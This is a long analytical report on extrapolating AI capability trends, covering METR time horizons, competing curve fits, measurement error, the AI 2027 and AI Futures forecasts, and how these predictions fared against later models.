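| Each doubling is shorter by | Time for five doublings | Horizon after 28.7 months | Horizon becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 35 months | 17 hours | Never |
| 5% | 31.7 months | 22 hours | After 140 months |
| 10% | 28.7 months | 32 hours | After 70 months |

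The rule is equivalent to a hyperbolic curve, with q at about 13.5 for 5% shrinkage and 6.6 for 10%. The starting horizon doesn't affect the date when the horizon becomes infinite. With 10% shrinkage, that happens after 70 months whether the horizon starts at one second or one week.

After 28.7 months, the horizons in the first and last rows differ by a factor of 1.9. METR says the error bars on real horizons have usually been about a factor of two in each direction. They are wider for recent models, such as Claude Opus 4.5, which METR estimated at 4 hours 49 minutes with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. A single measurement therefore can't distinguish a curve that never becomes infinite from one that becomes infinite in less than three and a half years.

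A real forecaster's task is harder because T is also unknown. A straight line on the logarithmic chart with a doubling time of 5.7 months stays within 12% of the 10% curve throughout the 28.7 months. The two don't differ by a factor of two until about ten months later. The forecaster couldn't tell them apart from a good fit to the first 28.7 months, but eventually could with new measurements.

An error that grows with task length could also make steady growth look like acceleration. If METR's estimates of human time were increasingly too high for longer tasks, reaching 90% too high for the longest, steady growth would look like the last row of the table. METR notes that most of its longer tasks have no timed human attempts, so a consistent error in their estimated times could distort the acceleration it measured in 2025.

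### Four shapes for one set of results

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026), by an independent analyst, compares several shapes using Bayesian statistics. A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, which is how plausible each value is considered before seeing the data, and then updates it using the data. As in the ECI, the analysis assigns each AI model an ability and each task a difficulty. Difficulty rises with the time a person needs, but it also has a random part, because tasks of the same length vary a lot in difficulty.

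The analyst modeled ability over time as a straight line, a quadratic curve, a power law or an S-curve with a ceiling. A straight line in ability corresponds to exponential growth in the horizon. All four predicted held-out results about equally well but gave very different forecasts.

| Shape of ability over time | Average date for a one-month horizon | Average date for a 125-year horizon | 95% range for 125 years |
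|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | July 2032 | June 2031 to October 2033 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 | December 2028 to January 2033 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 | July 2028 to March 2032 |
| S-curve | Almost never | Almost never | None given |

The 125-year horizon is one guess at the level an AI would need to replace a company's programmers. The straight line and the quadratic differ by 10 months on when AI reaches a one-month horizon and by 31 months on when it reaches 125 years. Each range assumes that its shape is correct, so none includes the uncertainty about which shape to use. The ranges are also too narrow because, as the analyst acknowledges, the calculation treats the human times as exact.

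The analyst also tried a curve with a finite-time singularity. The data hardly moved the estimated date of the singularity from the prior, so the estimate mostly reflects the analyst's starting assumption. The date is a sloppy parameter, meaning that the data constrain it only weakly, as with the critical time in a crash fit.

The data constrained estimates of the recent pace. The straight line gave a doubling time of 4.3 months, with a 95% range of 3.7 to 5.1, and the power-law fit suggested that growth slower than exponential was unlikely. But the main analysis used only METR's newer data set, which begins at about the time of the 2024 speed-up. When the analyst added the older models, the four shapes still fitted about equally well, but none matched the speed-up closely. The analyst didn't try a line with a break, which did well in other comparisons, including Epoch AI's test of eight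 curves.

### Errors counted in minutes

Soon after METR measured GPT-5 in August 2025, a contributor to an online forum fitted the hyperbolic curve to its horizons. Like the LPPL, the curve came from the physics of critical points. With q set to 1, its squared error was a third of an exponential's, and the fitted horizon became infinite on 6 November 2025. That date moved to 6 May 2026 with q at 2 and to 15 November 2026 with q at 3. The contributor noticed that the last date was close to von Foerster's doomsday for the world's population.

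A reader then found a mistake in the comparison. The contributor had fitted the hyperbola to the horizons but the exponential to their logarithms, and had then measured both errors on the horizons, so only the hyperbola had been fitted to minimise the error used to compare them. When the reader fitted the exponential to the horizons too, its total error was 0.107, compared with 0.141 for the hyperbola with q at 2. The contributor checked the calculation, agreed and put a correction at the top of the post.

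The original results were already weak evidence that the exponential was better. The hyperbola's error kept falling until q reached 40, and a hyperbola with a very large q is almost an exponential, because (1 − x/q)^(−q) approaches e^x as q grows. The contributor had limited q to 3, partly because such exponents are usually close to 1 in physics. Each extra unit of q delayed the predicted singularity by about six months, so this limit largely determined the date. METR had found that an exponential fitted much better than a hyperbola for models released up to March 2025.

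Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, made a similar comparison, which favoured an S-curve. They fitted a logistic curve to the horizons of 15 frontier models and found that its inflection point had already passed, on 6 June 2025. The average squared error was 27 for the logistic curve and 340 for METR's exponential.

This comparison has the same flaw as the hyperbolic one. Ge and colleagues fitted the logistic curve to horizons in minutes, while METR had fitted its exponential to their logarithms, and the two curves were compared by their squared error in minutes. That measure also gives almost no weight to the early models. If a curve predicts 24 seconds for GPT-4, whose horizon is about 4 minutes, it is wrong by a factor of ten but adds only 13 to the total squared error. Predicting 130 minutes for GPT-5 instead of 137 adds 49. A curve can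 therefore have a lower total error by fitting the last few models closely, even if it fits most of the earlier ones badly. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair and that the logistic curve has an extra parameter. They don't give the error for a single exponential fitted in minutes, which settled the hyperbolic case.

They also offer a more detailed model, in which a horizon is the product of two abilities, one from the basic language model and one from reasoning. Each ability follows its own S-curve. The first curve's inflection point came in November 2024, and the model predicted the second's for June 2026. Replacing the S-curves with exponentials gave 14 times the squared error. This comparison is fairer because both versions used the same fitting method, although the error was still measured in minutes.

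The two-part model gives a plausible reason for a slowdown. If each new technique improves quickly and then matures, and if the gains multiply, a series of breakthroughs can look like one long exponential until the breakthroughs stop. Ge and colleagues say that forecasters need knowledge of the field to judge whether another will come. A shortage of computing power could also cause a slowdown. In one calculation that assumes horizons depend on OpenAI's projected compute, AI reaches a one-month horizon at 80% reliability seven years later than it would under a simple extension of the trend.

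Newer results soon cast doubt on the single S-curve. A logistic curve levels off at twice its height at the inflection. GPT-5 came out two months after the supposed inflection with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, so the ceiling could hardly be more than about four and a half hours. Claude Opus 4.6 appeared in METR's results in the same month as the paper, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, according to Understanding AI. METR had enlarged its set of tasks by then, so this result is only roughly comparable with the earlier ones. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* also reports doubling times of roughly 3.5 months during 2025 and a large, though unreliable, jump at the start of 2026.

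The two-part model is harder to test because its projections stayed close to METR's exponential until July 2026, and METR's last update was in May. The Epoch Capabilities Index showed no sign of levelling off by November 2026.

These results don't rule out a higher ceiling. METR declines to fit logistic curves because their early part looks like an exponential, so small differences in the data produce very different ceilings. When a logistic curve reaches 10% of its ceiling, it is only 10% below the exponential it started out following, and at the inflection point it is 50% below. If measurements can be off by a factor of two, a forecaster couldn't detect the slowdown from a single measurement until about the inflection point.

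### Tasks of any length

Since the curves fit about equally well, much of the case for superexponential growth is theoretical. An AI that matched people at all tasks, however long, including projects that last for years, would have an infinite horizon. An exponential never becomes infinite, so if such an AI is ever built, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially.

Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters behind the scenario *AI 2027*, argues that if AI systems acquire skills at a constant rate, each doubling of the horizon will eventually take less time than the one before. His reason is that moving from one-hour to ten-hour tasks may require many new skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, while moving from one-year to ten-year tasks may require few.

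If the skills argument is right, the difficulty of very long tasks for AI will rise more slowly with the time they take humans. That could happen, since the curve Nguyen and Fithian fitted is already nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, but the curve could also become steeper. METR's tasks reach only about 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that longer ones would follow the same pattern.

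The argument about infinite horizons also depends on what the horizon measures. An AI could outperform people at every task length and still have a finite 50% horizon, because METR's measure requires a fixed rate of success, whatever rate people achieve. METR's fitted success curves fall as tasks get longer, and the horizon can become infinite only if the curve becomes flat. People's success rates also fall on longer tasks. Andrew Wiles took about seven years to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, but many able mathematicians had tried and failed, so it would be strange to call the proof a task that mathematicians can do in seven years.

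Another objection is that the argument shows the curve must bend upwards if it is to reach infinity, but gives no reason for the bend to come soon. A forecaster who believed that a ten-year horizon was enough for an AI to do all human work, and then learned that full human ability requires an infinite horizon, would have a reason to expect that ability later.

A time horizon can also become infinite without a sudden gain in ability. One critic imagined measuring chess computers by how long a grandmaster would need to think about each move to beat them. That time would have risen steadily for years, then become infinite once the computers were unbeatable, even though their chess was still improving at its usual pace.

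### Horizons relative to human reliability

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes a measure that suits the argument better. It defines an AI's horizon as the longest task at which the AI is more reliable than the people METR timed. Both success rates fall as tasks get longer. If a is the height of a fitted success curve for one-minute tasks, on METR's logistic scale, and b is its steepness, the two curves cross where

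log₂ H = (a_AI − a_human)/(b_AI − b_human)

The AI starts out more reliable than people, so a_AI is larger, but its curve falls more steeply. As its steepness approaches the human value, the denominator approaches zero and the horizon grows without limit. This can happen even if the AI still fails at some tasks, as long as it loses reliability no faster than people do.

By this measure the horizon had doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period. The analyst compared exponential and hyperbolic fits using Akaike weights, which convert AIC scores into shares that add up to 1. For the human-relative horizon, the hyperbola received 0.99 and the exponential 0.01. For METR's 50% horizon, the exponential was slightly ahead, at 0.55 to 0.45. The analyst left GPT-2 and GPT-3 out of the comparison, and warns that both results depend heavily on which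 models are included. The hyperbola implied that AI would overtake METR's human participants at every task length in September 2026.

Claude Opus 4.5 had a human-relative horizon of 444 billion minutes, or about 845,000 years, up from 440 minutes for the model before it, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Most of the jump came from the change in steepness, which was 0.58 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, 0.40 for Opus 4.5 and 0.38 for the human participants. The result is extremely sensitive to the gap in steepness between Opus 4.5 and the human participants, which is only 0.02. Doubling that gap to 0.04 would halve the logarithm of the horizon and shorten the horizon from 845,000 years to about 15 months.

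The human data are also weak. METR has said that its participants had little incentive to finish long tasks, and their fitted success rate at 16 hours was only 22%. If better-motivated people would succeed half the time, the horizon of Opus 4.5 falls to 36 minutes, slightly less than that of the older model, even though its own results on the tasks are unchanged. There is a good theoretical reason for the human-relative measure to become infinite, but the date depends on how reliable people are at tasks that few of them have attempted under proper conditions. With the stronger human baseline, the fitted date moves from September to the end of December 2026.

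### When AI helps to build AI

AI could also accelerate its own development, which would speed up progress on any measure. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, examines when such a feedback loop produces a singularity. Many models assume that ability A grows at the rate

dA/dt = k × A^r

As with the crash hazard, growth is exponential if r is 1 and reaches infinity at a finite date if r is higher. Superexponential growth always leads to a singularity in these models because of the formula they use. If ability A instead grows at the rate A × ln A, growth is still superexponential, but ability remains finite at every date.

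Ord argues that the continuous formula also leaves out an important delay. An AI has to design, train and test its successor before the successor can contribute, and Ord calls the time this takes the generation time. Suppose each generation takes six months and squares the ability of the last, from 2 to 4, then 16, 256 and 65,536. Ability doubles once in the first generation, then two, four and eight times in the next three, so the doubling time falls from 6 months to 3, 1.5 and 0.75. This growth is extremely fast, but only two generations fit into a year, and ability is finite after each one.

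A singularity requires generation times to shrink so quickly that infinitely many generations fit into a finite period. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described such a case in 1985. If computers do the research that doubles their own speed, and the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on, so their speed becomes infinite after four years. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that real generation times can approach zero, because training a model and making chips both take time.

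Shrinking doubling times therefore lead to a singularity only if they come from generations that keep getting faster. Ord accepts that a hyperbola could still describe progress well for a while before it fails, and growth without a singularity could be fast enough to be dangerous.

Ord's result applies to abilities that rise by a finite amount in each generation. A human-relative horizon can jump from hours to infinity between two models, because it becomes infinite once the AI's success curve is no steeper than the human one. An infinite horizon would then describe how the AI compares with people, and the AI's ability would still be finite.

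### From *AI 2027* to the AI Futures model

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent within a few years. One of the forecasts behind it extended METR's trend to a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do all the coding work of a company's best engineer much faster and more cheaply. The forecasters gave an exponential and a superexponential curve about 40% probability each. In the superexponential case, each doubling took 10% less time than the last, so with a first doubling of 4.5 months, the horizon became infinite after 45 months.

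A computational physicist who examined the code objected that neither the data nor the stated arguments supported this curve. The model fixed the rate of shrinkage at exactly 10%, with no uncertainty, even though the forecast date depended heavily on it. When another reader changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035. The physicist also fitted two three-parameter curves to METR's data, and they fit almost equally well. By 2030, one gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months.

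The forecasters accepted several of the criticisms. They agreed, for example, that their "exponential" case was also superexponential, because it included a separate speed-up from AI research. In *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, they wrote that some of the physicist's points had helped them develop a replacement.

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes that replacement, the AI Futures model. It forecasts the arrival of an "automated coder", an AI that could replace a company's whole coding staff. The horizon now grows with effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms), so progress slows if companies can't keep expanding their supply of chips. AI's contribution to research speeds up the growth of effective compute. Separately, the model allows each doubling of the horizon to require less effective compute than the last,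 on the grounds that the horizon must eventually become infinite.

Replacing that last assumption with exponential growth, while keeping Kokotajlo's other settings, delays the automated coder by five years, to 2034. Using the recent doubling time of about four months moves the exponential forecast up to 2030. METR got its range of 2028 to 2050 by varying the same assumption, which is the model's "Doubling Difficulty Growth Factor" parameter. Thomas Kwa of METR later built a simpler version of the model with eight parameters, which predicts that AI will do 99% of AI research and development in about 2032.

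Kokotajlo prefers the superexponential curve for theoretical reasons but doesn't treat the speed-up since 2024 as good evidence for it. Other benchmarks sped up too, including some that the theory gives no reason to expect to grow superexponentially. Companies had also greatly expanded reinforcement learning, and they can't keep expanding it at the same rate once it takes up most of their training compute. If that expansion caused the speed-up, growth should slow again.

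In a discussion of *Q1 2026 timelines update* (2026), one of the forecasters said that a METR trend "very obviously going superexponential" would lead to much shorter forecasts. METR's data may not be able to show such a trend. In May 2026, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and it added no more models to the chart. In the example that starts from a one-hour horizon, the 10% curve reaches 16 hours after 24 months and the exponential curve after 28, and the two are less than a factor of two apart through both dates.

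## Measurement error and the small number of AI episodes

METR's time-horizon estimates become unreliable above 16 hours because few of its tasks take people that long. The shortage of long tasks also affects estimates of shorter horizons.

### 228 tasks in about 80 families

In January 2026 METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228. The 228 tasks fall into about 80 families of similar tasks, so they provide less information than 228 unrelated tasks would. METR therefore weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so that a family of 16 tasks counts four times as much as a family of one, rather than 16 times.

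Only 31 of the tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR has human times for just five of those; the lengths of the other 26 are estimates. The original suite had only 14 tasks that took between one and four hours, the range that frontier models' time horizons were moving through in 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 60% of the tasks between one and two hours long, but none of the six between two and four hours, most of which were cybersecurity contests. Those six failures helped lower its horizon to 59 minutes.

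Cotra puts Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval spans more than three and a half doublings, or about 16 months of progress at the pace METR has measured since 2023. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise because all the models attempt the same tasks, so an unusually hard selection lowers all their scores.

METR's change of suite showed how much the choice of tasks matters.

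| Quantity | Original suite | Enlarged suite |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon of GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
| Horizon of GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| Horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes |
| Doubling time since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Doubling time since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The long-run doubling time stayed the same, partly because METR kept its old estimates for the three earliest models. Recent doubling times shortened by about a fifth, although no model had changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

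Short trends are more sensitive to measurement error because they contain fewer doublings. If a horizon doubles 11 times in six years, the doubling time is 6.5 months, and a twofold error in the last measurement changes it to 6 or 7.2 months. If the horizon doubles three times in one year, the same error changes a doubling time of 4 months to 3 or 6. METR's data are therefore much better for measuring the long-run pace than for showing whether the pace has recently changed.

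### How easy tasks change a 12-hour horizon

In March 2026 METR published a note on how its modelling choices affect its results. It had just corrected a software mistake that had penalised steep success curves and so made every fitted curve too shallow. For a strong model, most tasks are shorter than its horizon, so its results on them determine the left side of the curve, and a shallower curve then reaches 50% at a longer task length. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones, so the mistake had also slightly exaggerated the growth in horizons.

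The shape of the fitted curve can make a model's 50% horizon fall when its results improve. Opus 4.6 occasionally fails tasks that take people only a few minutes. When METR changed all the model's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the best-fitting curve became steeper and reached 50% at a shorter task length. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. Other reasonable curves lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%. A curve with the same steepness for every model best predicted results on families of tasks left out of the fit.

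A few tasks can change a horizon estimate as much as the choice of curve. Of the 228 tasks, 34 are public, and leaving them out cuts the horizon of Opus 4.6 from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, a difference equal to about three months of progress. Almost all of that difference comes from RE-Bench, a set of five machine-learning research tasks. On four of them, success rates rose from between 0% and 50% for Opus 4.5 to between 86% and 100% for Opus 4.6. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects that the result simply reflects how much a handful of tasks can move a horizon.

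The task lengths are also noisy. METR found that 80% of individual human times were within about a factor of three of the true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates were within a factor of four. Many of the tasks that appear longest were probably overestimated by chance, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. Correcting for this might lower those horizons by about 30%, but METR couldn't rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%.

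Accounting for failed human attempts moves the estimates in the opposite direction. METR averages only successful attempts, so its times leave out people who worked for hours and gave up. ErnestScribbler found that including the failures raised horizons by 28% to 47%, but changed doubling times by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The analysis could not test for another bias that might have a larger effect. If the people who attempted the harder tasks were more skilled, those tasks would seem shorter than they are, and METR would have understated the growth in horizons.

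Most of these changes keep Opus 4.6's horizon within its published interval, and METR considers the selection of tasks a larger source of error than the method of analysis. Longer tasks would help most, but models have improved faster than METR has added them. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called even the enlarged suite "nearly saturated". In June, METR (2026) tried 38 of its hardest software tasks on Claude Mythos 5 and could not set an upper limit on the model's abilities, so the test would have missed a large jump. METR judged the model to be roughly on trend, partly because of evidence that Anthropic supplied. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that these capabilities were also "getting harder to measure".

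### Lucky records and related models

Charts of the frontier usually show only models that set a record when they came out. This makes the frontier look too high, because a model is more likely to set a record if its measurement error is positive. If two models have the same true ability, the higher of their scores will be too high by an average of 0.56 standard deviations of the measurement error. With ten such models, the highest score will be too high by an average of 1.54 standard deviations.

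The bias can also create false growth. Suppose that scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) have a typical error of 2 points, and that companies release two leading models one year and ten the next. The record will rise by about 2 points even if the new models are no better. This effect cannot explain the whole speed-up of 2024, since Epoch AI also found the speed-up when it used the main numbered releases of three companies, whether or not they set a record.

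A record score that is too high by chance can also make progress appear to pause, because later models have to beat it. If GPT-4's true ECI score was 120 instead of 126, which is within its range of uncertainty, the frontier rose by 6 or 7 points during the year that GPT-4 appeared to lead.

METR's chart also has gaps because METR measures only some models, and it warns readers not to treat its results as a complete record of the most capable models. At its last update, in May 2026, the chart had no horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.3.

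The models on the chart are closely related. Of the 20 that METR analysed in its March note, 11 came from OpenAI, eight from Anthropic and one from Google. Four of the OpenAI models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.3-Codex, appeared within about six months. If several releases share one good base model or training method, they will all be above the old trend, like the market forecasts of 2010 that came true in the same week. An analyst could check for this by leaving out a whole family of models at a time instead of random models.

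The choice of test tasks also depends on which models exist at the time. A co-author of the time-horizon paper explains in a note published by METR that its researchers mostly create tasks that models can't do yet but may be able to do in one or two years. This can favour newer models. If two equally able models each solve half of 100 tasks, with no relation between which tasks they solve, a new benchmark made of the 50 tasks the first model failed will give it a score of 0% and the second about 50%. The effect is smaller in practice because real models fail many of the same tasks, but it still makes models released after a benchmark look better than the models used to design it.

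### Does the 2024 speed-up come from the tests?

The ECI and METR's time horizons both sped up in 2024, but they could share an error. A critic of both measures points out that many new benchmarks appeared at about the same time as the first reasoning models, and that most of these benchmarks tested mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning. Benchmarks released since the start of 2024 also have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones, so they separate strong models from weak ones more sharply. The ECI estimates a slope for each benchmark, which should correct for this, but the correction assumes that all the benchmarks follow the same kind of S-shaped curve.

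METR's suite similarly joins a set of very short software tasks to a set of longer ones with many steps. A model that improves from 99% to 99.5% reliability on each step will do barely better on one-step tasks, but its chance of completing a 100-step task will rise from 37% to 61%. Steady improvement could therefore look like a speed-up when the frontier moves from the short tasks to the long ones.

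The range between 2 and 30 minutes, where Fithian found that AI difficulty hardly rises with human time, could have had the same effect. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, had a horizon of about 6 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of about 60 minutes. Leading models therefore crossed much of that range just when horizon growth seemed to accelerate. Growth should have slowed once they were past it, but between February and November 2025 the longest horizon rose from 60 minutes to 320, doubling about every 3.7 months. The range may have helped to produce the bend in 2024, but it can't explain the fast growth that followed.

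A simulation could test the shared-error explanation. Researchers would create artificial models that improve at a constant rate, give them the real benchmarks with their release dates, difficulties and slopes, and calculate the ECI and time horizons as usual. They would need to let the success curves differ in shape, because a simulation built on the ECI's own assumptions could not show that those assumptions were wrong. If both measures still accelerated in 2024, their agreement in the real data would be weak evidence of a real speed-up.

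Another test would use a single set of tasks, chosen without regard to what current models can do. Researchers could draw jobs at random from several years of paid software work, group them by length, and run old and new models on all of them. If a bend appeared in this data too, benchmark design would be an unlikely cause. WeirdML V2's steady trend fits the shared-error explanation, though its record is short.

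### Two or three speed-ups in 17 years

Even with perfect measurements, forecasters would have few past changes in the pace of AI progress to learn from. These are the main ones analysts have proposed since 2010.

| Proposed change | Why it might or might not count |
|---|---|
| Training compute sped up between 2010 and 2012 | Strong evidence of a lasting change |
| A separate trend of very large training runs began in late 2015 | Weak evidence, since researchers picked out the large systems by eye |
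| Compute for the largest models slowed in 2018 | A slowdown whose size depends on two AlphaGo systems from 2017 |
| Compute for language models slowed in 2020 | A change within one group, as language models caught up with the largest systems |
| Capabilities sped up in 2024 | Several measures of largely the same models, so one episode at most |
| Progress sped up again in late 2025 or 2026 | Possible, but recent and perhaps a continuation of 2024 |

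Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR assessed Anthropic and estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought that AI's own contribution to research probably caused most of the increase. That would differ from the cause usually given for 2024, but the two are connected if reasoning models made AI useful for research. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The sharp fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss from February 2026 adds some support because it involves another company and another measure, but it could be part of the same episode.

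That leaves two speed-ups that are reasonably distinct, or three with the latest one. A simple Bayesian calculation indicates how much they reveal about the chance of another. It treats each of the 17 years from 2010 to 2026 as either containing the start of a speed-up or not, with the same unknown probability p every year. Before seeing the record, it considers every value of p between 0 and 1 equally plausible. After k speed-ups in n years, the plausibility of each value is proportional to

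p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

and the average estimate of p is (k + 1)/(n + 2). The last row of the table applies the same calculation to the 11 Hong Kong crashes between 1970 and 2008 that met Brée and Joseph's rule, each of which fell in a different year.

| Record | Events | Years | Average estimate of yearly chance | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI speed-ups, without the latest | 2 | 17 | 16% | 5% to 31% |
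| AI speed-ups, with the latest | 3 | 17 | 21% | 8% to 38% |
| Hong Kong crashes | 11 | 39 | 29% | 18% to 41% |

With two episodes, the rate could be anywhere from one speed-up in about 20 years to one in about three, so the chance of at least one in the next three years could be anywhere from 13% to 67%. The top of the range is about six times the bottom for AI, compared with a little over twice for Hong Kong. At the rate of the past 17 years, AI would take between 60 and 95 years to have 11 speed-ups.

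The true uncertainty is greater, because 2010 is not a neutral starting point: analysts often choose it because progress sped up around then. OpenAI's compute record goes back to 1959, and two episodes in those 68 years would give an average estimate of only 4%. That figure may be too low, since nobody was measuring AI capabilities in a comparable way for most of the period. The assumption of a constant yearly chance is also doubtful. If AI now does a large share of AI research, a speed-up may be much more likely than it was in the 2010s, and the earlier years would be a poor guide to the current chance.

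Market researchers have many more cases to study than AI forecasters do. Johansen and Sornette's survey alone covered 49 exceptionally large falls in various markets, though some were related. Even with that many cases, researchers disagree about whether a recognisable pattern comes before a crash. Two or three speed-ups are far too few to establish what usually comes before a change of pace in AI.

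### Advantages over market prices

One advantage of AI curves over share prices is that they rarely fall, whereas a market can lose years of gains in a few weeks. A record cannot fall by definition. Progress also tends to last because a company that has trained a better model can keep using it, and competitors can often copy the methods. An AI forecaster can therefore be fairly confident of the direction of change and has to estimate only its speed.

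Researchers can also repeat and improve AI measurements, whereas they can't rerun the months before October 1987 to see whether the same pattern appears. METR runs each model six times on each task, or roughly 1,000 runs in total, and can estimate the error in a horizon by resampling the tasks. When its new suite doubled the number of long tasks, the upper limit for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. The extra tasks make each model's measurement more precise, but they don't add more models or more changes of pace. METR also re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models on the new suite, partly because some were no longer publicly available.

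The third advantage is that no traders are trying to profit from the curve. If investors believed a crash was due in June, many would sell in May, and the crash would come early or take another form. An AI company that believes in a rising trend has no similar reason to stop it, and may buy more chips to keep up. Publicity can still distort the measurements, because developers can train models on any kind of task that a computer can grade. According to the METR note, this makes it hard to create automatically graded tasks that don't overestimate performance in real work.

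## How AI trend forecasts compared with later models

In 2025 and early 2026, forecasters extrapolated AI trends to predict specific values and dates. Later models show how accurate some of these forecasts were. Because time horizons grow by doubling, errors are easiest to compare in doublings. If a horizon turns out to be 20 hours, a forecast of 10 hours was one doubling too low, and a forecast of 5 hours was two doublings too low.

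### METR's two growth rates

In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues reported that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Growth since 2024 looked faster, doubling about every four months, but *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, notes that this early sign was based on only six data points. The table projects horizons at both rates, starting from the 59-minute horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time. The last three measurements come from METR's data file, as listed in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

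| Model | Seven-month doubling | Four-month doubling | Measured horizon (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 1.7 hours | 2.5 hours | 2.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 2.4 hours | 4.7 hours | 4.9 hours (2.7 to 10.4) |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 3.0 hours | 7.0 hours | 12.0 hours (5.3 to 60.6) |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3.7 hours | 10.0 hours | 17.4 hours (8.5 to 55.1) |

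The seven-month line was too low for all four models, by an average of 1.4 doublings, and fell below all three intervals. The four-month line was off by an average of 0.4 doublings and stayed inside all three. It gave a much better forecast, although in March 2025 a careful statistician would have had good reason to distrust a rate based on six points. Three of the four models come from one company, however, so the four results are closer to one success than to four separate ones.

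### AI 2027 and its changing scores

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, included a superexponential curve for the 80% horizon. In August 2025, when GPT-5 had just scored 25 minutes, a commenter on *tdko's Shortform* (2025) read 4 hours off that curve for the end of the year. The best model released by December, GPT-5.2, reached about 66 minutes, so the curve was 1.9 doublings too high. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a seven-month doubling time gives 41 minutes for the end of 2025 and a four-month doubling time gives 88, both much closer to GPT-5.2's result.

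Another reader in the same discussion checked the scenario's forecast for SWE-bench, a benchmark in which models fix reported bugs in real software. The best score was about 64% when *AI 2027* came out, and the scenario forecast 85% by the end of August. The score rose to 75%, about half the predicted gain.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions*, the AI 2027 team's review of its own forecasts, estimated that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted and judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on schedule. The 65% figure is an average over categories, chosen because seven of the 15 individual predictions concerned computing power. Averaging the 15 directly gives 75%, and their median is 84%.

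By August 2026 the score had risen to between 70% and 90%, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). But the update left out the old predictions, including those for benchmarks in mid-2025, and this may explain part of the rise. In a discussion at Second Thoughts, one author explained that a very low score for AI's boost to research came mostly from a new estimate of the initial boost.

Three months later, forecasters who had overestimated progress in 2025 seemed to have underestimated it in 2026. Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's assessment of Anthropic that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, a level that *AI 2027* had predicted for five months later. In August, even the most aggressive version of their own model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November. METR's estimate is uncertain, so this result is less settled than a benchmark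 score.

### Curves that bend

The forum contributor who fitted hyperbolas in August 2025 obtained one with an exponent of 2 that became infinite on 6 May 2026. Starting that curve from GPT-5's measured horizon gives horizons of 6.4 hours for Opus 4.5, 21 hours for Opus 4.6 and 201 hours for Mythos Preview, which are too high by 0.4, 0.8 and 3.5 doublings. A trend that doubles every seven months from the same starting point was too low by 0.6, 1.5 and 1.8 doublings. The hyperbola was the more accurate of the two in February 2026, but by April it was much less accurate, because a curve near its singularity can add several doublings in a few weeks.

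Other forecasters published extrapolations in early 2026. *METR Time Horizons* used two trend lines, one growing about threefold a year before 2024 and the other about tenfold a year since. Zero Shot Press' *The Autonomous Frontier* (2026) forecast time horizons of 10 hours by spring 2026 and 40 hours by early 2027, doubling about every four months. The blog *AGI Progress Journal* fitted a curve whose doubling time, then about 77 days, kept shrinking. The table also includes Ge and colleagues' single S-curve, which had a ceiling of about four and a half hours.

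| Forecast | Curve | Value forecast | Measured | Error in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | Superexponential | 4 hours at 80%, end of 2025 | 1.1 hours | 1.9 too high |
| Forum post, August 2025 | Hyperbola | 201 hours, April 2026 | 17.4 hours | 3.5 too high |
| *METR Time Horizons*, early 2026 | Two lines | 11 hours, April 2026 | 17.4 hours | 0.6 too low |
| Ge and colleagues, February 2026 | S-curve | At most 4.5 hours | 17.4 hours | 2.0 too low |
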